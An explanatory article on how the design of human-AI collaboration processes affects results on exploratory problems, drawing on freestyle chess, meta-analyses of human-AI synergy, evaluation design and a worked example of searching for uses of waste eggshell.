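# Human-AI collaboration on exploratory problems: how the process of combining human and machine judgement shapes the result

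## What exploratory problems are and why the process matters

In human-AI collaboration, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis, a product design or a proof. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set out the idea in 1960 in "Man-Computer Symbiosis". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) recounts that computers of the day helped to solve problems that someone had already formulated, and that Licklider wanted them to help formulate problems too, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and did the evaluating.

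Organisations now use AI on problems they have not solved before. In *Combining Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Raisch and Fomina (2025) argue that machines can take over routine tasks, but that exploratory tasks need people and AI together, and the outcome then depends on the process. "Process" here means the order and rules by which people and AI produce, combine and choose between contributions.

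### Routine and exploratory problems

An exploratory problem, unlike a routine one, has no established method and often no agreed measure of success when work starts. For a company that makes kettles, forecasting next month's sales of an existing model is routine. The company has years of monthly figures and a standard way to fit a forecast, and at the end of the month it can measure the forecast's error. Working out what to sell to people who have stopped buying kettles is exploratory. A product that does not yet exist has no sales record, finance and marketing may disagree on whether success means profit or new customers, and the company will eventually see sales figures only for the one product it launches, not for the alternatives.

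A similar contrast appears in laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the results guide the next choice. Many of these systems pick temperatures or concentrations within ranges that people have set. Inventing an experiment is a different problem, with no list of candidates to choose from. The inventor starts with a hypothesis, background knowledge, the available materials and a description of the equipment, and has to produce a workable protocol whose possible outcomes would distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals.

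People usually automate a routine problem by fitting a model to past cases and applying it to new ones. In King's account, they generally give the model four things: the problem, a fixed representation of inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. An exploratory problem may come with none of them. Without an answer key, nobody can compute an error rate. With few past cases (the kettle company may have launched a dozen products, each into a different market), the model has little to learn from. If people dispute the goal, an optimiser still needs a single target, so whoever chooses it settles the dispute, perhaps without noticing.

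Machines may still be able to explore. King's robot Adam, which worked on yeast genetics, made new discoveries by forming hypotheses, running experiments to distinguish between them and updating their probabilities. But people had fixed the kind of experiment it could run, and King finds the same limit, in varying degrees, in every AI scientist built so far. The claim that exploratory problems need a human-machine hybrid is probably best read as a claim about what machines can currently do alone, which changes over time.

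### Problem-solving as search

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the behavioural theory of the firm, a line of organisation research that Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert developed in the 1950s and 1960s. The theory assumes that people and organisations have too little attention and information to compare all their options. Instead they search, which means they look at a few possible solutions at a time, usually close to what they already know, and stop when they find one that is good enough. The search space is the set of possible solutions. In an exploratory problem, search also includes working out what the problem is.

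A person or an AI searches with a representation, a simplified picture of the problem that keeps some features and drops the rest, rather than searching the world directly. For example, BACON, a program that Simon built with Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, looked for laws in tables of numbers by testing whether ratios, products or differences of the columns stayed constant. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P), illustrates this kind of search. D is measured in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and P in Earth years.

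| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the search tries their ratio. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again and gets D³/P², which is constant. The search needs only three steps because someone had already chosen distance and period as the variables to examine. Given each planet's colour and brightness instead, the same procedure could run indefinitely without finding the law. King considers it an unresolved challenge for a machine to change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers never specified.

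Human experts depend on representation too. In a 1973 study of chess players, William Chase and Simon argued that strong players quickly recognise familiar configurations, and that this recognition guides which moves they examine. They argued that strong players therefore don't cope with the game's complexity simply by examining more moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) places this study among the foundations of the field.

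A search also has scope, which is how far it departs from existing knowledge, and depth, which is how thoroughly it reuses that knowledge. Kettle engineers search deeply when they comb through twenty years of their own patents and customer complaints, and they widen the scope when they look at how hospitals heat water. A company can do both if it has the budget. Raisch and Fomina's model predicts that three ways of dividing the search between people and AI lead to more distant, more local or more recombined solutions than people reach alone.

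### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide decisions differently, into prediction, which is estimating what is true or what will happen, and judgement, which is deciding how much each outcome is worth. AI has made prediction easier, but a prediction alone does not determine what to do.

Suppose an AI system estimates that a new product has a 20% chance of success. Success would bring in £10 million and failure would cost £1 million, so the expected value of a launch is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, a gain of £1.2 million. The brand manager thinks a flop would also damage the company's name and puts the cost of failure at £3 million. The expected value is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3, a loss of £0.4 million. Both calculations use the same forecast, but they give different answers because they value failure differently. A launch has a positive expected value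 only if failure costs less than £2.5 million, and sales data won't show whether to value it above or below that figure.

In routine work, someone decides once how to weigh the possible outcomes and builds that judgement into the system, as when a bank fixes how many sound loans it will refuse in order to avoid one bad one. In exploratory work, people have to revisit the judgement because they often discover what they care about only when they see the options. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) adds that a decision also requires someone to set objectives, select data and act, so a better forecast improves only one part of it.

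### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a combination of people and AI "works" can mean two things. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means that they do better than the better of people alone and AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) puts this formally for problems with a correct answer X. Call the person's unaided answer H, the AI's answer A and the final joint answer F. Augmentation requires

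Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X),

and synergy requires, in addition,

Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

Suppose a person gets 60 cases in 100 right, an AI gets 80 and a joint process gets 72. A manager who compared the joint process only with the person would see a gain of twelve cases and keep it, even though the AI alone would get eight more right. Synergy was still possible. If the person is right on ten of the twenty cases that the AI gets wrong, a team that always followed the correct judgement would score 90.

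Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone point out in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) that most people who praise human-AI teams have synergy in mind, meaning that the team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone; otherwise they would use the better of the two. Many experiments test only augmentation, which requires the team to outperform just the person. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of their meta-analysis, found that combinations performed, on average, 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.35 worse than the better of the two.

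Management writers also use "augmentation" in another sense. *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) defines it as people collaborating closely with machines on a task, and automation as machines taking the task over. This definition of augmentation describes how the work is arranged, whether or not the results are good.

### The freestyle chess tournament of 2005

The claim that process can matter more than the quality of the people or the machines goes back to chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, had the idea of letting people and chess programs play as partners. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998, with a PC beside each player. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov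 attributed the draw to the machine nullifying his advantage in calculating tactics.

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. By Kasparov's account, teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two amateurs won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies them as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire, club players with American ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and four chess engines (programs that evaluate positions and choose moves). In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his partner, who was rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5.

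Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. His famous conclusion was that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a powerful computer working by itself. He found it even more striking that such a team could also beat a strong player who had a machine but used it with a worse process.

This evidence is suggestive but rather thin. The final lasted four games, nobody tested the same players with different processes, and Kasparov describes the winning method in a single sentence. A later analysis, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, covers all eight tournaments in the series, which ran from 2005 to 2008. It uses a stronger engine from 2013 to compare 850 freestyle performances with a nearly equal number by unaided computers. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move that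 engine rated best, where parity would have given them about 50. They were slightly below parity on two measures of average error. The teams therefore had an advantage over machines on only one of the three measures, even in the years when people remember that advantage as overwhelming.

### What happened when the engines improved

In "centaur" chess, a person and chess engines play as a team. According to the economist Tyler Cowen in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person decided which engine to follow when the engines disagreed, and usually didn't contribute chess judgement. That role lasts only while the engines disagree in ways that a person can resolve.

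Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, described how engines have changed the game in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). Correspondence players may legally use engines and have days to think. Edwards could once improve on the engines' advice through research. In one game, the engines of the time favoured castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards knew that Black could blockade that endgame and draw, so he played a rook move whose merits lay beyond the engines' search depth, and won. Since engines built on neural networks arrived, strong correspondence events regularly finish with no decisive games. Edwards took his title with two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error. TechSpot puts the engine Stockfish at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of former world champion Magnus Carlsen.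 Under the standard rating formula, a player 800 points behind expects about one point from a hundred games, although engine and human ratings are only roughly comparable.

Krakowski and colleagues followed 112 players through ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017. (In engine tournaments the program plays alone, but people choose and tune it.) Draws rose from 39% of ordinary games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. In ordinary chess, a player one standard deviation stronger was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. That advantage almost disappeared in centaur chess, where one standard deviation in past results with engines was associated with a 7.6-point higher chance of winning. Skill with engines was unrelated, or possibly negatively related, to ordinary chess strength, which fits the story of the two amateurs. Because the study compares centaurs with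 other centaurs, it shows what separated good teams from bad ones but cannot show that the teams beat an engine playing alone. The researchers also found no source that explained exactly how people added value in engine tournaments.

Combining players well still improved play after the human role disappeared. Cowen cites work by Tom Zahavy and colleagues, who combined up to ten game-playing systems, starting from DeepMind's AlphaZero, and got better play than from AlphaZero alone. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) pairs a superhuman engine with a program that imitates human moves, and finds high potential for synergy between them. A trained network took over the person's former job of deciding whose move to play, and did it better than a chess expert.

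Chess is a poor model of an exploratory problem in one important respect. It has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so a program can learn whose judgement to trust by playing games and counting wins. The kettle company can't count wins this way, which is a reason to expect that people will stay useful there for longer, and that nobody will notice promptly when they stop being useful. A process that outperformed both the people and the AI working alone with last year's AI needs testing again with this year's.

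### The steps of a joint process

A team that takes on an exploratory problem with AI has these steps to design:

1. Measure what people achieve alone, what the AI achieves alone and what the two achieve together.
2. Choose the order in which people and AI search.
3. Decide who sets the tasks and who carries them out.
4. Generate candidate solutions without narrowing their range.
5. Select the candidates worth pursuing.
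6. Merge the human estimate with the AI's estimate.
7. Check the result by proof, experiment or expert review.
8. Decide when a person should review the AI's output and when to overrule it.

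## Measure people alone, AI alone and the two together

Before choosing a process, an organisation needs to measure how well its people alone, the AI alone and the two together do on the same problems. Many organisations measure only two of the three, and even researchers rarely test the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* come with an AI-alone test.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which doctors working without AI had a median score of 74% for diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that compared only the two groups of doctors would conclude that GPT-4 was no use for diagnosis. With the third score, it would conclude that GPT-4 was better than the doctors at these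 cases but that they gained almost nothing from using it, which is a reason to change how doctors use the model rather than the model itself.

Measurement is more reliable than people's impressions of how well AI helps them. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Users can even be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders them. In a 2025 trial cited by Margondai and colleagues, AI tools made 16 experienced software developers 19% slower, but the developers believed they had been 20% faster.

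### Fake hotel reviews, worked through

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked people to decide whether reviews of Chicago hotels were truthful or deceptive. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, report that people alone were correct 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. The combination was 14 points more accurate than people alone (augmentation) but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone (a synergy loss).

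The loss understates how much the combination wasted. Suppose that the person's errors and the AI's errors were independent, so that the AI was no more likely to fail on the reviews that people found hard. Out of 100 reviews, the two would then have done about this well:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Person wrong | 33 | 12 | 45 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

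At least one of them would have been right on 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 of the reviews, or about 88%. They disagree on 48 reviews in the table, and because every review is either truthful or deceptive, one of them must be right each time. If the team kept every answer on which they agreed, it had 40 right and needed 29 of those 48 to reach 69, a success rate of 60% on the disagreements. Tossing a coin would have settled 24 of the disagreements correctly, and always choosing the AI's answer would have settled 33.

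Independence is an assumption here. With the same three averages, the share of reviews on which at least one party is right could lie anywhere from 73%, if people were right only where the AI was, to 100%, if the two never failed together. An organisation can find its own figure only by recording both answers case by case. (Correlated errors matter most when merging two estimates, which a later section covers.)

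Cabrera and colleagues simulated the AI in this experiment and told participants that it was 90% accurate. They fixed its answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 reviews drawn from the whole collection, 2 of 5 very short reviews and 1 of 5 with more than three exclamation marks, a total of 22 out of 30 (73%). That score therefore depends on how many reviews of the last two types the researchers included. If these had made up a fifth of the sample instead of a third, the same AI would have scored 82%. An AI-alone figure is only useful if it comes from the mix of cases that the organisation actually gets.

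Some participants also saw a warning on the awkward reviews that gave the AI's accuracy for that type, 40% or 20%. Only this group did significantly better than people without AI. They gained mostly by following the AI more often on the ordinary reviews, and did no better on the ones with warnings. The warnings could have helped far more. Each review had two possible answers, so reversing an AI that is right 20% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time. Anyone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer wherever a warning appeared would have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87%, without reading any of them.

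The same researchers ran the same design with photographs of birds, and this time the combination worked. People alone identified 81% correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The ceiling would be about 95% if their errors were independent. People who saw the AI's answer without a warning did worse on two similar woodpeckers than people with no AI, but they recovered with the warning. They could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew they had to, whereas knowing that the AI was unreliable about short hotel reviews didn't help anyone spot a fake. However, with about 25 people in each condition, a gap of 4 points in either direction could easily be chance.

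### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many of them tested several conditions or measures.

The studies measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

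g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average score of the human-AI combination, M₂ is the average score of whatever it is compared with, s is the standard deviation of scores, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
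| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where people were the better party | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where AI was the better party | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On the imaginary test, the combinations scored on average 6.4 points above people alone but 2.3 points below whichever of people or AI did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score below what the AI achieved alone.

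In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That would fit both the bird and hotel review results, but it is a hypothesis, because they compared different experiments and nobody randomly assigned people to be better or worse than their AI.

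About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which participants choose from a fixed set of options. About 10% came from creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types of task is statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks alone isn't, since it rests on only 34 effect sizes. The result for creation tasks is more encouraging and more relevant to exploratory work, but it is also less certain. It may also partly reflect how well people and AI performed separately. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI alone clearly beat people at decisions, while the two performed about equally at creation.

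The results varied widely. The researchers estimate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error, and the features they coded explain only some of it, so an organisation can't use the average to predict its own results. The meta-analysis also excludes every task that either people or AI could not attempt alone, because there is no solo result to compare with the combined one. It therefore gives no guidance on such tasks, which surely include some exploratory problems.

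### What the referees and later critics objected to

The first draft of the meta-analysis, from 2023, covered 25 studies from a single year and added two experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the referees found this too narrow, so the researchers dropped both experiments and built a larger meta-analysis. One referee also disliked the term "weak synergy" for cases where people did better with AI than without, since the same is true of using Google or Word. The researchers changed the term to "augmentation".

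Another referee pointed out that hospitals and courts keep people involved mainly because they fear rare, disastrous errors, which barely affect average accuracy. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI alone makes 20 errors, two of them severe, while a process with human review makes 30 errors, one of them severe. The AI alone is more accurate, at 98% compared with 97%. But if a minor error costs £500 and a severe one £100,000, the AI's errors cost £209,000 and those of the reviewed process £114,500. With these error counts, errors cost less under human review whenever a severe error costs more than eleven times as much as a minor one.

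Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and proposed measures that weight each type of error by its expected cost. The argument still depends on reviewers catching the severe errors, and two in a thousand are too few to show whether they do. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers find.

Margondai and colleagues also point out that most of the 106 experiments predate modern language models and used fairly simple classifiers. That objection has weakened somewhat since October 2026. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, in an almost entirely different set of studies, and its synergy result is, if anything, worse, at −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments. That result rests on 54 experiments, and AI agents extracted the data with only small human checks. Still, the loss seems to persist with newer AI.

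*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) re-examines all 74 papers and makes a different criticism, about how the experiments treated their participants. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 told participants whether they had been right. Without that feedback, people have little chance of learning when to trust the AI.

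Studies without feedback had a synergy of −0.17 and studies with it +0.12, although the interval for the difference just includes zero. The difference was larger among studies in which the AI explained its answers, where synergy was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. This is promising but not established, because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally and only 24 effect sizes had both feedback and explanations.

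Averages over a whole session can also hide learning. In the hotel-review experiment, the accuracy of people who saw warnings rose by about 0.6 points with each review, or 18 points over the thirty reviews. If their accuracy averaged 69% and rose steadily at that rate, it would have ended near 78%, above the AI's 73%. With so few people this could be luck, but it is a reason to plot results over time before rejecting a process.

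If people need prompt and accurate feedback to learn when to trust an AI, they will learn slowly on exploratory problems whose outcomes arrive after two years or never. A company can partly make up for this by letting its staff practise on old cases with known outcomes.

### Conversation and one-way advice

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people a finished recommendation to accept or reject. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed what happens when people can talk to the AI. They used an existing dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396, covering mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone, then others with one of two language models, assigned at random.

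People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. People working with GPT-4o did better than either people or GPT-4o alone, which is synergy. The gap between the two models was 32 points when they worked alone but only about six when they worked with people, so their solo scores overstated how much better a partner GPT-4o was.

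To find out who benefited, the researchers gave each person two abilities. The chance of a correct answer is

alone: logistic(θ − β)
with AI: logistic(κ − β − γ)

where θ is the person's ability alone, κ is their ability with AI, β is the difficulty of the question for someone working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when the AI is available. The logistic function turns the result into a probability: 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 73%. If skill with AI were just ordinary skill, a single ability per person would predict the answers equally well. It did not. The correlation between θ and κ was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, which allows a more precise estimate. The best people alone were thus likely, but far from certain, to be the best with AI. An organisation that staffs a joint process with its strongest unaided experts may be choosing by the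 wrong test, much as a chess club would have been in 2005.

Part of the difference seems to come from how people think about the AI they work with. The researchers had a language model rate each person's messages for signs that the person was considering what the AI knew, lacked or had misunderstood. People with higher ratings tended to get better results when working with the AI, but not when working alone. The researchers note that this does not establish a cause, since a clearly written request may get a better reply whatever its writer was thinking.

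A process that only chooses between two finished answers can't succeed on the 12 hotel reviews in 100 that both parties get wrong, but conversation can sometimes lead to the right answer. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, when both partners would probably have failed alone, teams did 4.6 points better than they would have by deferring to whichever partner was more accurate on that question, apparently because some of the correct answers came from the conversation.

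The researchers then applied a similar analysis to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but couldn't reply to it. These teams gained only on questions the AI got right, and they did worse than people alone on every question it got wrong. Overall, the teams achieved between 21% and 38% of the gain possible for someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI.

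The comparison is only weak evidence that organisations should replace recommendations with conversations, because the two datasets differ in their people, tasks and AI systems as well as in whether people could reply to the AI. Neither dataset required people to work out what the question was. The conversational data also come from models that are now old and from questions with known answers. Those questions were drawn from a test called MMLU, and Margondai and colleagues report that leading models were already scoring above 90% on it by 2025. A person can add little to a model that gets nearly everything right, so the gain over GPT-4o alone may not recur with a current model.

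### Measuring without an answer key

All these comparisons rely on someone knowing the right answer. Some exploratory problems end in something that can be checked, such as a mathematical proof. For most others, an organisation has to build its own measure, and the best available is usually a panel of experts who judge the results without knowing who produced them.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark shows that AI can be compared with human experts on a large scale. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and graded the results blind. They judged the best model of 2025 at least as good as the human expert in just under half of the tasks. Margondai and colleagues caution that agreement among the graders was limited.

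The kettle company could run a small version with twenty briefs, such as a hot-drink product for people who live in one room, each answered by staff alone, by the AI alone and by staff working with the AI. It randomly assigns staff to work alone or with the AI. For the AI-alone version, somebody pastes in the same brief that the staff received and uses the first answer. If that person asks for ten answers and picks the best, the result includes human selection and is no longer an AI-alone baseline. An assistant then puts all the proposals into one format, because layout and phrasing would otherwise reveal the AI text, and the panel scores them in random order.

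Each version should also get as much time as it would have in practice. On a set of AI research tasks that Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

How many experts a panel needs depends on how far they agree. The standard formula for the reliability of k pooled raters, where r is the reliability of one, is

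reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Riedl and Weidmann recruited 32 members of the public to rate conversations for signs that the user was thinking about what the AI knew. Reliability was 0.13 for a single rater and 0.83 for their pooled ratings. The table applies the formula to these raters and to a panel whose members agree more.

| Raters pooled | One rater's reliability is 0.13 | One rater's reliability is 0.40 |
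|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

One senior manager's verdict on twenty proposals may therefore be mostly noise. Having several panellists score the same few proposals first would show how closely they agree. If they barely agree, clearer criteria will probably help more than extra panellists.

Past problems with known outcomes provide a second measure, which doesn't depend on taste. The company can give people and AI the information it had before an old launch and ask them to forecast the result. However, the answer may be in the AI's training data. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence of this from a software benchmark. Given only a description of a bug, models could name the faulty file far more often in projects the benchmark used than in others. Unpublished internal cases and events later than the model's training data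 are safer. Employees who remember the launch shouldn't take part. Even then, old cases can test only whether a process forecasts well, not whether it would have found something better among the ideas the company rejected.

The organisation should set its criteria before anyone sees a result. Otherwise finance and marketing can each favour whichever process won on their own measure, with data to support it. A written plan should cover what the panel scores and how it weights each part, how time, cost and severe errors count, and how large a difference would change the choice of process.

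A standard test needs roughly 185 separate cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point difference between 55% and 69% correct, and about 2,000 to have the same chance of detecting the 4-point difference between 69% and 73%. Giving every condition the same problems reduces these numbers, but twenty briefs can still reveal only large differences. If the joint process scores slightly below the AI alone in a small trial, it is sensible to treat the two as about level, and the choice between them can be based on cost or the risk of severe errors.

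### When to measure again

A result of this kind goes out of date quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Margondai and colleagues report that when AI overtook human experts on a benchmark, it had repeatedly been well below them only a year or two earlier. A company that tests every two years could miss the entire change.

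Testing the AI alone twice a year, and again whenever the organisation changes its model, seems a reasonable minimum, though nobody appears to have tested any particular interval. Repeating the test takes little work, because the briefs already exist and only the panel has to spend time on it. Mixing some earlier proposals in with the new ones lets the organisation check whether the AI has improved or the panel has become more generous. Holding back a few briefs from each round also helps prevent staff from gradually tuning their instructions to the test.

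Retesting the joint process takes more resources, so it makes sense to wait for a reason, the clearest being that the AI alone has caught up with people alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combining the two had a positive effect when people outperformed the AI and a negative effect when the AI outperformed people, so a process that helped before the AI caught up may make results worse afterwards.

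## Choose the order in which people and AI search

Once an organisation knows how well its people and its AI do separately, it can decide which should search first. Raisch and Fomina distinguish three processes. In autonomous search, the AI looks for solutions and people choose among them. In sequential search, the AI helps to define the problem and people then solve it. In interactive search, people and AI work back and forth on both the problem and the solution.

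| | Autonomous | Sequential | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the problem | People, in a brief at the start | People, with the AI's analysis | Both, and they may redefine it at any point |
| Who proposes solutions | AI | People | Both |
| Who selects | People | People | Both narrow the field, and people usually decide |
| Predicted solutions, compared with unaided people | More distant | More local | More recombined |

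Raisch and Fomina derived the predictions in the last row from earlier research on how organisations search, and ran no experiment to test them. Their reasoning depends on what happens to each side's representation, its simplified picture of the problem.

### Why the order should affect the result

People search for solutions using the picture of the problem they learned from their trade, which leads them to exclude much of the search space before they start. An AI trained on many fields doesn't share that picture unless the brief includes it, and it can go through far more candidates than people can. In autonomous search, more of the solutions should therefore come from far outside the company's own field. The weak point is people's evaluation at the end, because their picture of the problem hasn't changed while the AI was searching. They judge distant solutions with the same picture that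 would have stopped them from finding any.

In sequential search, the AI reads more of the company's records than the staff ever could and finds patterns that change their understanding of the problem. This happens once, before they start solving it. They then use methods they already know, which increases the depth of the search but not its scope. Nothing they learn goes back to the AI, so its understanding of the problem doesn't change. *When humans and large language models collaborate problem finding illuminates* (2025) divides problem-finding into discovering a problem and defining it. An AI could help with either, and a company should know which it wants. For example, a system could help discover a problem by looking for anything unusual in the invoices, or help define one by explaining why disposal costs rose in March.

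In interactive search, people and AI each revise their understanding of the problem in response to the other's proposals. The AI suggests something from another industry, a person explains why it would fail in this factory, and the next suggestion takes the explanation into account. The model predicts recombination because each round can combine a distant idea with detailed local knowledge. A chatbot usually retains what it learns this way only until the conversation ends. If a colleague opens a new chat the next morning, the chatbot starts again from its original understanding, unless somebody has saved the reasons for rejecting the earlier ideas.

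### A waste material, three ways

Suppose a company breaks eggs, sells the liquid to bakeries and throws away 2,000 tonnes of wet shell a year. At £80 a tonne, disposal costs it £160,000. Eggshell is mostly calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk, with a thin protein membrane on the inside.

For an autonomous search, the managers write one brief asking for uses that bring in more than they cost. The AI returns a long list that includes a filler for plastics, a raw material for bone grafts, a catalyst for making biodiesel and a powder that absorbs acid gases in factory chimneys. None of these relates to food or farming. The managers choose the filler because they can ring a plastics firm and ask for a price. Nobody at the company knows how to assess a bone graft, so the managers drop that idea without examining it.

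For a sequential search, the AI gets five years of disposal invoices, weighbridge records and maintenance logs. It finds that a quarter of the weight is water and leftover egg white, and that the contractor charges extra for loads that smell. The problem is now that shell leaves the factory wet, so the staff decide to spin and dry it, which removes 500 tonnes and saves £40,000 a year before the cost of drying. Then they offer the dry shell as lime to the farms that supply the eggs, whose lorries otherwise go home empty. Each part of this solution was already familiar to someone at the factory.

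In an interactive search, a process engineer asks the AI about the plastics filler, then objects that the membrane would scorch when the plastic is heated. The AI suggests removing the membrane and mentions that makers of food supplements buy it for its collagen. The engineer wonders whether the centrifuge that already recovers egg white could separate the membrane from the shell. The company's goal has now changed from getting rid of one waste to making two products. The candidate combines a machine the company owns with a market it had never considered.

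The example illustrates the predictions but is not evidence for them. A real AI given the managers' brief might well have started with lime for fields, a well-known use for eggshell, because a language model asked an ordinary question often gives the most familiar answer. Whether autonomous search produces ideas far from the familiar ones probably depends on how people ask.

### When people question the proposals

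Two published letters responded to the model. In one, Eicke, Foege and Nüesch object that people don't simply accept or reject what an AI proposes. They describe "iterative alternative evaluation", in which people question a proposal, the AI revises it, and people question it again. They argue that scope and depth therefore shift with every round, and level off as people tire.

If that is right, choosing a process doesn't determine the kind of solution. The managers with the eggshells could ask "what else?" after each answer, which widens the search, or "how would that work on our line?", which deepens it. After five rounds of either question, their autonomous search would be hard to distinguish from an interactive one.

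In one recent project, a person's questioning widened the search well after the AI would have stopped. *SailSearch* (2026) describes how the person worked on hard optimisation problems with two AI agents, an "ideator" that proposed approaches and a "worker" that built and tested them. The worker tended to recommend giving up on a whole family of approaches after a few small experiments failed. On one problem, it had concluded that a certain random structure was the best available. The person challenged that conclusion and took the evidence to the ideator, which drew on the design of error-correcting codes to propose six new approaches. The worker developed one of them into the final result.

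When the worker again recommended giving up, the ideator, as the person had done earlier, asked it to separate what it had tested from what it was concluding about the larger class of ideas. Software doesn't get tired as the letter describes, so the levelling-off may come later, or for different reasons, once an AI asks some of the questions. The episode is one of eleven that the researchers picked from their own records, and they had no second project without the challenges for comparison.

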